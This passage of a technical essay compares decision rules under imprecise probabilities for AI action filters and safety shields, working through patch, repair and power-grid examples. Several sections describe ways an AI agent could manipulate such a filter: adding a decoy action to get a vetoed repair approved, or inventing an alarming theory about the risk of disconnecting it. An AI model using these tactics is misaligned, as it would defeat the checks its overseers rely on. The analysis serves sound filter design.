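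For a filter, the theorem supports the form of the rule much more than it supports any particular veto. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from preferences, while a filter's designer starts with a set of theories that the evidence allows and needs a verdict. Nehring (2016), who discusses this model, argues that a representation theorem compactly redescribes a class of behaviour but does not explain it. Ellsberg's own rule shows that two filters with the same evidence can satisfy every axiom and still disagree. It gives a weight ρ to the expected utility under a best estimate and 1 − ρ to the lower expected utility. This is identical to Γ-maximin over a smaller set, in which every distribution has moved the fraction ρ of the way towards the best estimate, so the rule satisfies all the axioms. With the committee's average of 0.006 as the best estimate and ρ = 0.9, the patch's upper probability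 shrinks from 0.03 to 0.0084, and the filter permits the patch. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.018, and the filter vetoes the patch.

The urn choices are also weaker support than they first appear, because uncertainty aversion rules out preferring the unknown urn. A minority of people do prefer it, and Ellsberg did not consider them less reasonable than the majority.

The sure-loss argument, at least, gives no reason to abandon the rule. Every action that a Γ-maximin filter permits against a default of 0 has positive expected utility under every distribution in the set, and so does any bundle of such actions. A bundle that was certain to lose would have negative expected utility under all of them, so no bundle of permitted actions can be a sure loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin and two of its rivals avoid sure loss. They also note that a rule which violates independence can be incoherent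 over a sequence of choices, which a later section discusses.

### Objections to judging by one distribution

Γ-maximin ignores how many people hold a theory and how much support it has. If 999 members of a thousand-person committee give the patch a harm probability of 0.002 and one gives 0.03, the rule still vetoes the patch, although the average is barely above 0.002. Utkin and Augustin call the pure worst-case rule "overpessimistic" and prefer criteria that also use the upper expected utility.

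On the critical server, averaging would lead to a veto even if the other 999 members thought harm impossible, because a single member's 0.03 would put the average at 0.00003, thirty times the threshold. But for the original patch, a lone dissenter cannot bring the average up to *C* in any committee of four or more. The objection therefore has most force for actions with moderate losses, which probably make up most of what a filter sees.

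A defender can reply that support should determine which theories enter the set. A theory that has predicted the data badly should be left out, and if the remaining theories all fit equally well, counting how many agree only reflects the prior. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the set. A filter that admits the three Beta priors from the previous section needs 197 harmless installations before it permits the patch, the same number that Beta(2, 2) requires alone. If the designer also admits Beta(4, 4), the number rises to 393. The designer therefore still makes an arbitrary choice, now of the most pessimistic prior to allow rather than of a single prior.

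Another complaint is that the rule returns a definite answer even when there is no evidence. If the harm probability could be anything between 0 and 1, the patch's lower expected utility is −99, the utility of its worst outcome, so the filter vetoes it. Troffaes observes that Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, while the rules of the next two sections keep fewer options as beliefs become more definite. A veto alone does not show whether there is strong evidence of harm or none. But the filter can report the probability interval with its verdict, and a veto is defensible when nobody knows anything about the action.

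It is harder to learn from data when starting from complete ignorance. Suppose the patch's true harm probability is either 0.002 or 0.03, and the credal set gives the second value every prior weight from 0 to 1. Whatever the data, Bayes's theorem leaves weights of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the weights between them still cover the whole range, so *p*_hi stays at 0.03. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the general derivation and two responses. Peter Walley regarded complete ignorance as a trivial model of little practical use, and held that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

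Either response means capping the prior weight on the higher value, 0.03, and here the exact cap matters less than having one. With a cap of 0.9, the filter permits the patch after 110 harmless installations. With a cap of 0.99, it permits the patch after 194, and with no cap it never does.

If the default is worth 0, adding theories to the set can turn a permission into a veto but never the reverse, because the upper probability can only rise or stay the same. Investigating more theories can therefore reduce what a developer's system is permitted to do, which gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to stop looking. The same property protects the filter, because including a false theory can block useful actions but cannot let a harmful one through. An AI system seeking permission gains nothing by inventing theories and would have to get one removed.

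The guarantee depends on comparing one action with a fixed default. Suppose someone adds to the three-option example a theory on which a half-installed patch is unstable. On that theory the partial installation has a harm probability of 0.008, while installing everywhere stays at or below 0.009. The partial installation's lower expected utility drops to about −0.2, and Γ-maximin switches to installing everywhere. The larger set therefore leads to the installation with the higher upper probability of harm. The guarantee also fails if the default is risky.

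### Best cases, and mixtures of best and worst

Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin, chooses the option with the highest upper expected utility. By the same algebra as before, it permits an action exactly when *p*_lo < *C*. The patch has an upper expected utility of 0.8, so the rule permits it. Under complete ignorance it would permit every action with a positive benefit, so it is a poor candidate for a safety filter.

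The Hurwicz criterion ranks actions by a weighted average of their lower and upper expected utilities. Utkin and Augustin weight the lower by a caution parameter η and the upper by 1 − η, so the criterion is Γ-maximin when η = 1 and Γ-maximax when η = 0. For the patch, the value of installing is −2η + 0.8(1 − η) = 0.8 − 2.8η, which is positive only if η is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Rule | Value of installing the patch | Verdict | Permits when |
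|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | −2 | veto | *p*_hi < *C* |
| Γ-maximax | 0.8 | permit | *p*_lo < *C* |
| Hurwicz, η = 0.5 | −0.6 | veto | η*p*_hi + (1 − η)*p*_lo < *C* |
| Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 0.5 | −0.8 | veto | ρ × best estimate + (1 − ρ)*p*_hi < *C* |

The last column shows a limitation of the mixtures. When the default is worth 0, each mixture reduces the interval to a single number and applies the ordinary threshold. The Hurwicz rule with η = 1/7 uses 0.006 for the patch, which is the committee's average, and any other number in the interval corresponds to some other η. Evidence about the patch cannot determine η, because η expresses an attitude towards uncertainty. A designer who adopted imprecise probabilities to avoid picking an arbitrary point in the interval would still have to pick one, though only once and in public, as with a fixed *C*.

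Low values of η also conflict with uncertainty aversion. In the example from Schervish and colleagues, *f* and *g* are each worth 0.75 − 0.5η. This exceeds 0.5 whenever η is below one half, so the rule prefers either gamble to a mixture that pays 0.5 for certain. Every value of η that would permit the patch is below one half.

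## E-admissibility and maximality: rules that can keep several options

Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and mixtures of the two give each option a single score, so they produce a decision on the patch even though the best option depends on which distribution in the credal set is used. E-admissibility and maximality discard an option only if, under every distribution in the set, some alternative has higher expected utility. They return all the options that remain.

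The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility, where the E stands for expectation, in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Peter Walley is the main advocate of maximality. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) formally defines both. E_*P*(*d*) denotes the expected utility of option *d* under distribution *P*.

- *d* is E-admissible if there is a distribution *P* in the credal set such that, for every alternative *e*, E_*P*(*d*) ≥ E_*P*(*e*).
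- *d* is maximal if, for every alternative *e*, there is a distribution *P* in the credal set such that E_*P*(*d*) ≥ E_*P*(*e*).

E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which the option *d* has at least as high an expected utility as every alternative, while maximality allows a different distribution for each alternative. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal.

In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley pictures the credal set as a committee with one member for each distribution. E-admissibility keeps every option that is some member's favourite. Maximality removes an option only if all the members prefer the same alternative to it.

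### One action against one default

With only one alternative, the order of "for some probability" and "for every alternative" makes no difference, so the two rules coincide. For an action filter, they reduce to comparing the probability interval with the caution threshold *C*. Proceeding is at least as good as the default when *p* ≤ *C* and no better when *p* ≥ *C*, so the rules keep the action if *p*_lo ≤ *C* and the default if *p*_hi ≥ *C*. If *p*_hi < *C*, only the action survives and the filter permits it. If *p*_lo > *C*, only the default survives and the filter vetoes the action. Otherwise both survive and the filter is undecided, as with the patch, whose interval contains *C*.

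A filter that has to answer yes or no needs a convention for undecided cases, and the convention then fixes the whole rule:

| Position of the interval | Options kept | Verdict if undecided means veto | Verdict if undecided means permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*_hi < *C* | action | permit | permit |
| *p*_lo ≤ *C* ≤ *p*_hi | action and default | veto | permit |
| *p*_lo > *C* | default | veto | veto |

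The third column is Γ-maximin. The fourth is Γ-maximax, except when *p*_lo = *C*, where the earlier convention about ties gives a veto. So a designer who adopts E-admissibility or maximality for single proposals and treats every undecided case as a veto has built a Γ-maximin filter. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues more generally that aversion to ambiguity emerges as a "semi-rational" response when robust choices are forced to meet the usual consistency conditions.

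The undecided verdict matters in practice only if the system handles it differently from the other verdicts, for example by asking a person or collecting more data. It also differs from indifference, where two options are exactly equal in value and any improvement to one would settle the choice. Raising the benefit of the patch from 1 to 1.5 only moves *C* to about 0.015, which is still inside the interval. With the loss fixed at 99, the filter stays undecided for every benefit between about 0.2 and 3.06.

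A designer can also add escalation to the list of options. With the reviewer described earlier, who is always right and reduces utility by 0.3, escalating the patch has an expected utility of 0.7 − *p*. This is between 0.67 and 0.698 across the interval, so escalation beats the veto under every distribution and both rules discard the veto. Installing without review is still better than escalating if *p* is below about 0.003, so both rules keep installing and escalating. Someone still has to decide which of the two the filter should do. Γ-maximin chooses escalation because its lowest expected utility is 0.67, compared with −2 for installing.

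### Two repairs and a refusal

The two rules can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose a server has a fault with one of two possible causes, and the evidence puts the probability of the first cause, *q*, between 0.3 and 0.7. Repair A gains 10 if the first cause is real and loses 8 if the second is. Repair B gains 10 if the second cause is real and loses 8 if the first is. Refusing both repairs leaves the server as it is, which is worth 0.

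| Option | First cause | Second cause | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 10 | −8 | −2.6 | 4.6 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Repair B | −8 | 10 | −2.6 | 4.6 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | maximality, Γ-maximin |

Repair A is worth 18*q* − 8, repair B is worth 10 − 18*q*, and refusing is worth 0. The repairs are each worth 1 at *q* = 0.5, and at any other *q* the better one is worth more than 1. Refusing is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility discards it. Maximality compares refusal with one repair at a time. Refusing beats A when *q* is below 4/9 and beats B when *q* is above 5/9, so neither repair is better than refusing under every distribution, and maximality keeps all three options. Γ-maximin selects refusal, because each repair could have an expected utility as low as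 −2.6.

A fair coin toss between the repairs has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1, whichever cause is real. If the filter may toss the coin, the toss has a higher expected utility than refusing under every distribution, so maximality discards refusal too. Γ-maximin chooses the toss, whose lower expected utility is 1. Utkin and Augustin point out that under some criteria the best randomised action is better than any unrandomised one.

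Designers may have good reasons to forbid the toss. An auditor cannot reproduce a random verdict unless the system records the draw, and an agent could resubmit the same request until the coin falls its way. The figure of 1 is also an average over tosses, and on any single occasion the repair still gains 10 or loses 8. But if a loss of 8 on a coin toss seems unacceptable, the utilities are probably wrong, since a loss that bad should have had a larger number.

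A filter that checks one proposal at a time never compares all three options. Repair A has a benefit of 10 and a loss of 8, so its threshold is 10/18, or about 0.56. The probability that the second cause is real, in which case repair A does harm, is between 0.3 and 0.7. This range includes the threshold, so the filter is undecided, and the same is true for repair B. If undecided means veto, the filter refuses both repairs and the server stays broken. If undecided means permit, the filter approves whichever repair the agent proposes first, so the agent in effect makes the choice. Refusing is never best, but the filter would have to evaluate both repairs together to detect that.

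If a filter does consider several options and works from a short list of theories, its verdict under E-admissibility can depend on whether the credal set includes mixtures of those theories. Suppose leaving the server alone is worth 2 instead of 0, and the filter has two theories, one with *q* = 0.3 and one with *q* = 0.7. Repair B is worth 4.6 under the first and repair A is worth 4.6 under the second, so refusing is not the best option under either. But an equal mixture of the theories gives *q* = 0.5, where both repairs are worth 1 and refusing is best. E-admissibility therefore keeps refusal only if the credal set includes the mixtures. Maximality gives the same result with or without them, because an option that is better than another under both theories is also better under every mixture of them.

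### Troffaes's six bets

Troffaes applies five rules to the six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The table shows each bet's payoffs and the range of its expected utility.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, Γ-maximax |
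| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, Γ-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | neither rule |

Interval dominance, the subject of the next section, keeps bets 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

Bet 4 fails because its expected payoff is at most 2.30, while bet 5 always pays 2.35. Bet 1 beats bet 6 under every distribution in the range, since bet 6 is better only if the probability of heads is above 0.75, which is outside the range. Bet 5 is the one Γ-maximin chose in the previous section. Bet 2 is better than bet 5 when the probability of heads is below about 0.41, and bet 3 is better when it is above 0.35. These ranges overlap, so at every probability at least one of the two bets is better than bet 5. But no single bet is better than bet 5 across the whole range, so maximality keeps it.

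The sets in the example follow a general pattern that Troffaes proves. Once options that are inferior in every outcome are removed, each Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible, each E-admissible choice is maximal, and each maximal choice survives interval dominance. Each Γ-maximin choice is also maximal.

A Γ-maximax option is E-admissible because it is best under the distribution that gives its upper expected utility. Every alternative's expected utility under that distribution is at most the alternative's own upper value, which is no greater than the Γ-maximax option's upper value. An E-admissible option is maximal because no alternative does better under the distribution that makes it best. A Γ-maximin option is also maximal. If some alternative were better under every distribution, its lower expected utility would be higher too, and Γ-maximin would have chosen it instead. A Γ-maximin option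 need not be E-admissible, as bet 5 and the refusal of the two repairs both show.

### What pairwise comparison misses

Bet 5 also loses to a mixture that chooses bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8. The mixture has an expected utility of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and Troffaes suggests that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal for this reason. An E-admissible option can't lose to a mixture in this way, because under the distribution that makes it best, no alternative has a higher expected utility, and so no weighted average of the alternatives does either.

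Schervish and colleagues prove the converse for closed credal sets. If an option is not best under any distribution in the set, some mixture of the options that are best under at least one distribution beats it under every distribution in the set. For a closed set, E-admissibility and maximality therefore disagree only about options that some mixture always beats but no single alternative does. If every mixture is available, the two rules agree completely, a result they credit to Walley.

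The agreement can fail if the credal set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. One act yields 0.2 in every outcome, a second yields 1 in the first outcome and nothing otherwise, and a third yields −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. The credal set limits *p*₁ to at most 1/3 and *p*₂ to at most 2*p*₁, and where *p*₁ is 0.2 or less, *p*₂ must be strictly below 2*p*₁. The third act's expected value is 0.2 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂. This equals the first act's value only where *p*₂ = 2*p*₁, and there the second act is better, so the third act is never best. Yet no mixture of the first two acts beats it everywhere in the set. Maximality therefore keeps the third act even when mixtures are allowed, while E-admissibility drops it. De Bock mentions a more ordinary example, the belief that a coin is unfair, which excludes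 only a probability of exactly one half. A filter whose bounds take the form "at least" and "at most" has a closed set, so this exception should rarely affect it.

For filters, the more important question is whether a mixture that nobody can choose should count against an option. Bradley thinks it should not. It seems odd to reject an available option because it would lose if there were more options. By this argument, a filter that cannot randomize between the two repairs may refuse both, because neither repair is better than refusing under every distribution.

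E-admissibility can also be defended without the coin. If the designer cannot tell which distribution is right and gives each some weight, the weighted average is also in the convex credal set, and under it one of the repairs is worth at least 1. No weighting therefore makes refusal the best choice. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, requires an admissible option to maximise expected utility according to some distribution. He opposes "maximalists", who allow choices that no distribution makes best, and "maximiners", who he says mandate what maximalists allow. In the repair example, a maximalist is allowed to refuse both repairs, while a maximiner is required to refuse them.

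Someone who declines to weigh the distributions at all will not find Levi's requirement persuasive. That person can value refusal because it is the only option with no possible loss in expected utility. But this reason supports Γ-maximin and does little to support maximality, which permits either repair as readily as refusal.

*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality. Its rule keeps a maximal option only if the distributions that favour it over its alternatives lie within a certain distance of one another, which the designer sets. Refusal is at least as good as repair A only if *q*, the probability of the first cause, is at most 4/9, and at least as good as repair B only if *q* is at least 5/9. The two distributions must therefore differ by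 at least 1/9 in *q*, and the rule discards refusal if the designer sets the limit below that.

### Axioms for the two rules

De Bock shows which principles separate the rules. In this theory, a choice function takes any finite set of options and returns some of them. To reject an option is to be convinced that another option in the set is better, in the sense that it would be worth paying a positive price to switch. The person need not know which option that is or what the price would be. This definition implies several conditions. For example, adding the same gamble to every option should not change which ones are chosen, and positive combinations of acceptable gambles should stay acceptable. De Bock calls a choice function that satisfies all the conditions Archimedean.

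Two further conditions then produce the two rules.

- Mixing: if adding mixtures of the options to a set would guarantee that it contains something better than the status quo, the original options must already contain something better.
- Binarity: an option survives in a set exactly when it survives in a choice between itself and each of the other options, taken two at a time.

An Archimedean choice function satisfies mixing exactly when it applies E-admissibility to some set of distributions, and it satisfies binarity exactly when it applies maximality to some set. If it satisfies both, it maximises expected utility under a single distribution. A designer who wants more than one distribution in the credal set must therefore give up either mixing or binarity.

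In the repair example, E-admissibility violates binarity because it keeps refusal when either A or B is the only alternative but rejects it when both are available. Maximality violates mixing because it keeps refusal when the alternatives are A and B but rejects it when a coin toss between them is added, although the toss is just a mixture of the two. On De Bock's reading, rejecting refusal makes sense because one can be convinced that A or B is better than refusal without knowing which one is.

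Maximality compares options in pairs, so a filter limited to pairwise comparisons can apply it exactly, but such a filter cannot apply E-admissibility if there are three or more options. By Troffaes's count, maximality needs *n*² − *n* linear programmes for *n* options, but E-admissibility needs only *n* slightly larger ones. With ten options, that is 90 programmes for maximality and 10 for E-admissibility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of rules for a related theory of uncertainty, suggests finding the maximal options first and testing only those for E-admissibility.

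### Adding an option to remove the refusal

Bradley counts the failure against E-admissibility. His example has the same structure as the repairs, with two bets that each gain 10 or lose 5 depending on a coin toss, and a third option worth nothing. Under union consistency, a diner who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should still accept steak when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this principle, and maximality satisfies it.

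Nehring argues the opposite, that robust choice inherently depends on its context and can legitimately break the standard consistency conditions. That seems right for the repairs, since a second repair does change the case for leaving the fault alone. The argument is less reassuring when the list of options comes from an AI system that is trying to get one of them approved.

Suppose the agent wants repair A and submits it alone. E-admissibility keeps both A and refusal. If the filter then chooses the more cautious of the two, it vetoes A. The agent next submits A together with a variant of repair B that has utility −9 if the first cause is real and 10 if the second is. Repair A is better than refusing when *q* is above 4/9, and the variant is better than refusing when *q* is below 10/19, or about 0.53. For every *q*, at least one of them is better than refusing, so E-admissibility discards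 refusal. The more cautious choice is now A, with a lower expected utility of −2.6 compared with −3.3 for the variant, so the filter approves A. The agent gets A approved without misrepresenting anything, by adding a second action that gains in the case where A loses.

This manoeuvre fails under maximality, because to remove the refusal the agent would need a single action that beats refusing under every distribution, and a filter should permit such an action anyway. A filter that uses E-admissibility can avoid the problem by comparing each proposal with the default alone, but it will then miss cases in which two actions together do make refusal a poor choice.

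### Choosing among the options that remain

Both rules also face the complaint that, if the filter keeps both the patch and the default, whatever it does next may look as arbitrary as choosing a single prior.

How serious this is depends on what it means for a rule to keep an option. Bradley distinguishes a strong reading, on which all the remaining options are equally good, from a weak reading, on which the rule has only rejected the others. He illustrates the weak reading with a vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes on a menu but may still have preferences among the rest. He argues that no rule for sets of probabilities clearly deserves the strong reading, and he recommends maximality as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice. De Bock also treats the remaining options as incomparable, without endorsing each of them.

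An action filter that permits every surviving option uses the strong reading, which is how it ends up following Γ-maximax. On the weak reading, the filter has positive grounds to permit the patch only if the patch survives and the default does not.

The weak reading also helps with another of Bradley's examples, in which both rules keep an option that hardly anyone would choose. Nothing is known about a coin's bias. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays 1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and 0.01 otherwise. If the coin is fair, the first is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.011. But if heads is impossible or certain, the second is better by 0.01, so both rules keep it. One extreme distribution is enough to keep a poor option on the list, and in a filter it could also keep a harmful action there.

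Levi answers the charge of arbitrariness by adding a second stage. Schervish and colleagues, who include Levi, describe his theory as lexicographic. E-admissibility comes first, and other considerations, such as an index of security, apply only to the options that pass. Bradley reports that Levi recommends choosing the E-admissible option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is Γ-maximin applied to those options.

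When one action is compared with one default, the second stage makes Levi's rule agree with Γ-maximin. By Troffaes's theorem the Γ-maximin choice is always maximal, and with two options it is therefore also E-admissible, so Levi's rule vetoes the patch. The two rules differ on the six bets. Bets 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, and Levi's rule chooses bet 3, the most secure of them, with a lower expected utility of 2.28. Γ-maximin chooses bet 5, which guarantees 2.35. Compared with bet 5, bet 3 gives up at most 0.07 and gains 0.35 if the probability of heads is 0.7. With the repairs, the second stage does not decide between A and B, because they have the same lower expected utility.

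The second stage adds its own inconsistency, which let the agent above get repair A approved. The filter vetoed A when it was the only proposal, but permitted it when the agent added a variant of B that the filter did not choose. Bradley gives a betting example of the same form, credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld, and calls the violated principle contraction consistency. In his restaurant version, a diner who has ordered chicken switches to steak on learning that there is no fish. Replacing E-admissibility with maximality in the first stage would remove the inconsistency, but it would also make the rule the same as Γ-maximin, because the option with the highest lower expected utility always survives maximality.

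Jansen and colleagues suggest another way to compare the surviving options, by measuring how large a part of the credal set makes each of them best. One of their measures is the greatest distance between two distributions that favour the same option. For the patch, harm probabilities from 0.002 to 0.01 favour installing, a distance of 0.008, and those from 0.01 to 0.03 favour the default, a distance of 0.02. A filter that followed the larger part would veto the patch. In general, this rule compares the midpoint of the interval, here 0.016, with *C*, as the Hurwicz criterion does with η = 0.5. Minimising worst-case regret, a rule that Bradley also discusses, gives the same test when a single action is compared with a default. Regret is the gap between an option's expected utility and that of the best option under the same distribution, and it reaches 2 for installing the patch and 0.8 for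 leaving the server alone.

The size of each part is an unreliable guide, though, because it depends on the scale. The lower theory's probability is one fifth of *C*, and the higher theory's is three times *C*. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for rare harms, about 59% of the interval favours installing the patch, so choosing by the larger part would give the opposite verdict.

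## Interval dominance, and filters whose refusal carries risk

Interval dominance discards an option only if the option's upper expected utility is below some alternative's lower expected utility, which is a stricter condition than maximality's. A filter needs to compare each option only with the Γ-maximin choice, which has the highest lower expected utility, as Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) do in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*. Among Troffaes's six bets, the rule keeps bet 6 because its upper expected utility of 2.78 is above the Γ-maximin choice's lower expected utility of 2.35, even though bet 1 has a higher expected utility than bet 6 at every probability in the range.

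### A default with a known value

When the default is worth 0 under every distribution, interval dominance and maximality give the same result. Interval dominance discards the action when its upper expected utility is below 0, and the default when the action's lower expected utility is above 0. These conditions are equivalent to *p*_lo > *C* and *p*_hi < *C*, respectively, as under maximality, so interval dominance also leaves the patch undecided.

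The default need not be safe or have a value of 0. Suppose the server has a security flaw that the patch would close, and that without the patch it loses its data through this flaw with a known probability of 0.04. Leaving the server alone is then worth 0.04 × (−99) = −3.96. Installing the patch is better when 1 − 100*p* > −3.96, that is, when *p* < 0.0496. The whole interval for *p* lies below this, so Γ-maximin, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit the patch. The rules agree because the default has the same expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.

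### Cutting off a controller that a power grid depends on

The agreement ends when the value of the default is uncertain too. For example, an AI controller runs part of a power grid when a surge in demand may be coming, and it proposes to bring reserve generators online. If the filter vetoes this, it disconnects the controller, and the grid stays at its last settings. The weather determines whether the surge comes, so the verdict does not affect the surge's probability *s*, which the evidence puts between 0.1 and 0.6. The reserve generators halve the loss in a surge but waste some fuel if no surge comes.

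| Option | Surge | No surge | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | 2 | −5.2 | 0.8 |
| Default (disconnect the controller) | −20 | 3 | −10.8 | 0.7 |
| Proceeding minus default | 10 | −1 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Proceeding is worth 2 − 12*s* and the default 3 − 23*s*. Proceeding is therefore better by 11*s* − 1, which is positive when *s* is above 1/11 (about 0.09), as it is for every distribution in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore discard the default and permit the action. Γ-maximin also permits it, because its worst-case expected value is −5.2, compared with −10.8 for the default.

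Interval dominance does not settle the choice, because the two expected-utility ranges, −5.2 to 0.8 and −10.8 to 0.7, overlap. If the filter treats undecided cases as vetoes, it disconnects the controller, even though disconnecting is the worse option at every probability consistent with the evidence. Kikuti and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One of their two actions has the higher expected utility throughout that range, yet interval dominance does not rule out the other.

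This happens because interval dominance evaluates each option separately. The −5.2 for proceeding assumes that a surge has probability 0.6, while the 0.7 for the default assumes 0.1. Both options face the same surge, so no single distribution gives both numbers. The rule treats the options as if each had its own surge, with a probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. That would be reasonable if the options depended on unrelated facts. If the default's outcome depended on whether a backup battery was charged, and the filter knew equally little about the battery, proceeding could well be the worse option, and maximality would not decide between them either.

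In this example, interval dominance would require far more evidence than the decision does. If the lower probability of a surge stayed at 0.1, the upper probability would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.108 before the rule permitted the action. Alternatively, the payoff from proceeding would have to be more than 5.9 higher in both outcomes.

The remedy is to subtract the default's utility from the action's in each outcome before computing a range. The difference is 10 in a surge and −1 otherwise, and its expected value lies between 0.1 and 5.6. Interval dominance permits the action when this range is compared with 0. With only two options, this test is the same as maximality. The test requires a model of what the default would do in the same circumstances as the action, so a separate overall estimate of the default's risk is not enough.

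### Limits that ignore the default

A filter that limits the upper probability of harm from the action, but does not account for the default, vetoes the controller's proposal. If harm means a loss from a surge, its upper probability is 0.6, which exceeds even a limit of one half. The caution threshold computed from the action's own payoffs, as if the default were worth 0, is lower still, at 2/12, or about 0.17. Disconnecting the controller has the same probability of harm and twice the loss, but the filter does not evaluate that option.

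In the 2024 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail that tended to overestimate harm rejected almost all actions, which produced few deaths and little reward. Refusal there at worst ended the episode, but on the grid, rejecting almost all actions would repeatedly disconnect the controller.

A shield is a filter that blocks a learning agent's actions using a model of the agent's environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts two kinds of threshold for shields. An absolute threshold permits an action only if its probability of avoiding harm is at least a set value. A relative threshold permits an action only if that probability is at least a set fraction of the best available action's. If both are set to 0.6 and the best action avoids harm with probability 0.75, the absolute threshold requires a probability of at least 0.6 and the relative one requires at least 0.45.

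An absolute threshold can rule out every action, in which case the paper recommends taking the best one available. In the grid example, if a surge has probability 0.6, proceeding and the default each avoid a loss with probability 0.4, so an absolute threshold of 0.6 rejects both. A filter that then falls back on the default ends up with the larger loss. The relative threshold permits both and leaves the choice to the controller.

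The method Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. In the grid example the odds are equal, so the controller's proposal would pass any cut-off above zero. It would also pass if proceeding lost 40 in a surge instead of 10, because the measure ignores the size of the loss. The paper's claims assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and it leaves settings where withholding carries risk to a separate analysis. For systems that act, it calls for a conservative default action or policy.

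Counting only the harm that an action adds relative to the default can also mislead. The probability of no surge is between 0.4 and 0.9, and in that case the controller's proposal leaves the grid 1 unit worse off than the default would. The default adds no harm relative to itself, so a filter that counts this added harm but not the 10 units the proposal saves in a surge would veto the proposal.

Some definitions measure harm against a fixed benchmark instead, and the choice of benchmark can change which option counts as less harmful. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses a patient with two options. The first guarantees a state worth 0.5. The second leads to an outcome worth 0 with probability *p* and otherwise restores full health, worth 1. Measured against full health, the first does harm of 0.5 and the second an expected harm of *p*, so the second does less harm whenever *p* is below one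 half. Measured against a state worth 0.5, the first does no harm and the second an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the first does less harm whenever *p* is above zero. Comparing the expected utilities of the action and the default avoids this problem, because moving the zero of the scale changes both by the same amount.

### When an alarming theory wins permission

Two earlier results about Γ-maximin do not hold for the grid because they depend on the default being worth 0. The first is that adding theories to the credal set can never turn a veto into a permission. The second is that maximality becomes Γ-maximin if the filter treats undecided cases as vetoes.

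On a calmer day, the evidence might put the probability of a surge between 0.01 and 0.05. The default is then better by at least 0.45 under every distribution, so both Γ-maximin and maximality veto the proposal. If someone adds a theory on which the probability of a surge is 0.6, the lower expected utility becomes −5.2 for proceeding and −10.8 for the default, and Γ-maximin permits the action. A controller that wants permission can therefore gain by exaggerating the danger of disconnecting it.

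Maximality's verdict changes from veto to undecided, because the default is still better when *s* is 0.01. If the filter treats undecided cases as vetoes, the new theory doesn't change what it does, so the filter is protected against an invented alarm but also ignores a genuine one. Across the widened set, vetoing could be worse than proceeding by as much as 5.6, while proceeding could be worse than vetoing by at most 0.89, so a veto is no longer obviously the cautious choice. Escalation may not help either, since the surge could arrive before the reviewer answers, while the grid is still on its default settings. A better default, such as the backup controller in Safeguarded AI, would reduce the loss from refusing.

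Γ-maximin also depends on how the designer writes the utilities. If the designer sets the default to zero by subtracting its utility from every option's utility in each outcome, the lower expected utility of proceeding on the widened set is −0.89, and Γ-maximin vetoes the action it previously permitted. The subtraction doesn't change the verdicts of maximality and E-admissibility, as De Bock's conditions require, because both rules compare the options under one distribution at a time. Setting the default to zero is therefore harmless under every rule only if the default's expected utility is the same across the credal set.

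### Computing cost

Interval dominance needs little computation even when there are many options. When a finite list of bounds defines the credal set, each lower or upper expected utility takes one linear programme. Troffaes counts 2*n* programmes for *n* options, and Kikuti and colleagues reduce this to 2*n* − 1, because the Γ-maximin choice always survives and needs no second check. The table compares this with the counts for the other rules.

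| Rule | Linear programmes for *n* options | 2 options | 10 options | 256 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2*n* − 1 | 3 | 19 | 511 |
| Maximality, comparing all pairs | up to *n*² − *n* | 2 | 90 | 65,280 |
| Maximality, sorting the options first | up to (*n*² − *n*)/2 | 1 | 45 | 32,640 |
| E-admissibility | *n*, each larger | 2 | 10 | 256 |

The third row comes from *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019). The paper's method solves one further programme to obtain a distribution from the credal set, then sorts the options by expected utility under that distribution. An option cannot be better than a higher-ranked one under every distribution in the set, so half the comparisons are unnecessary.

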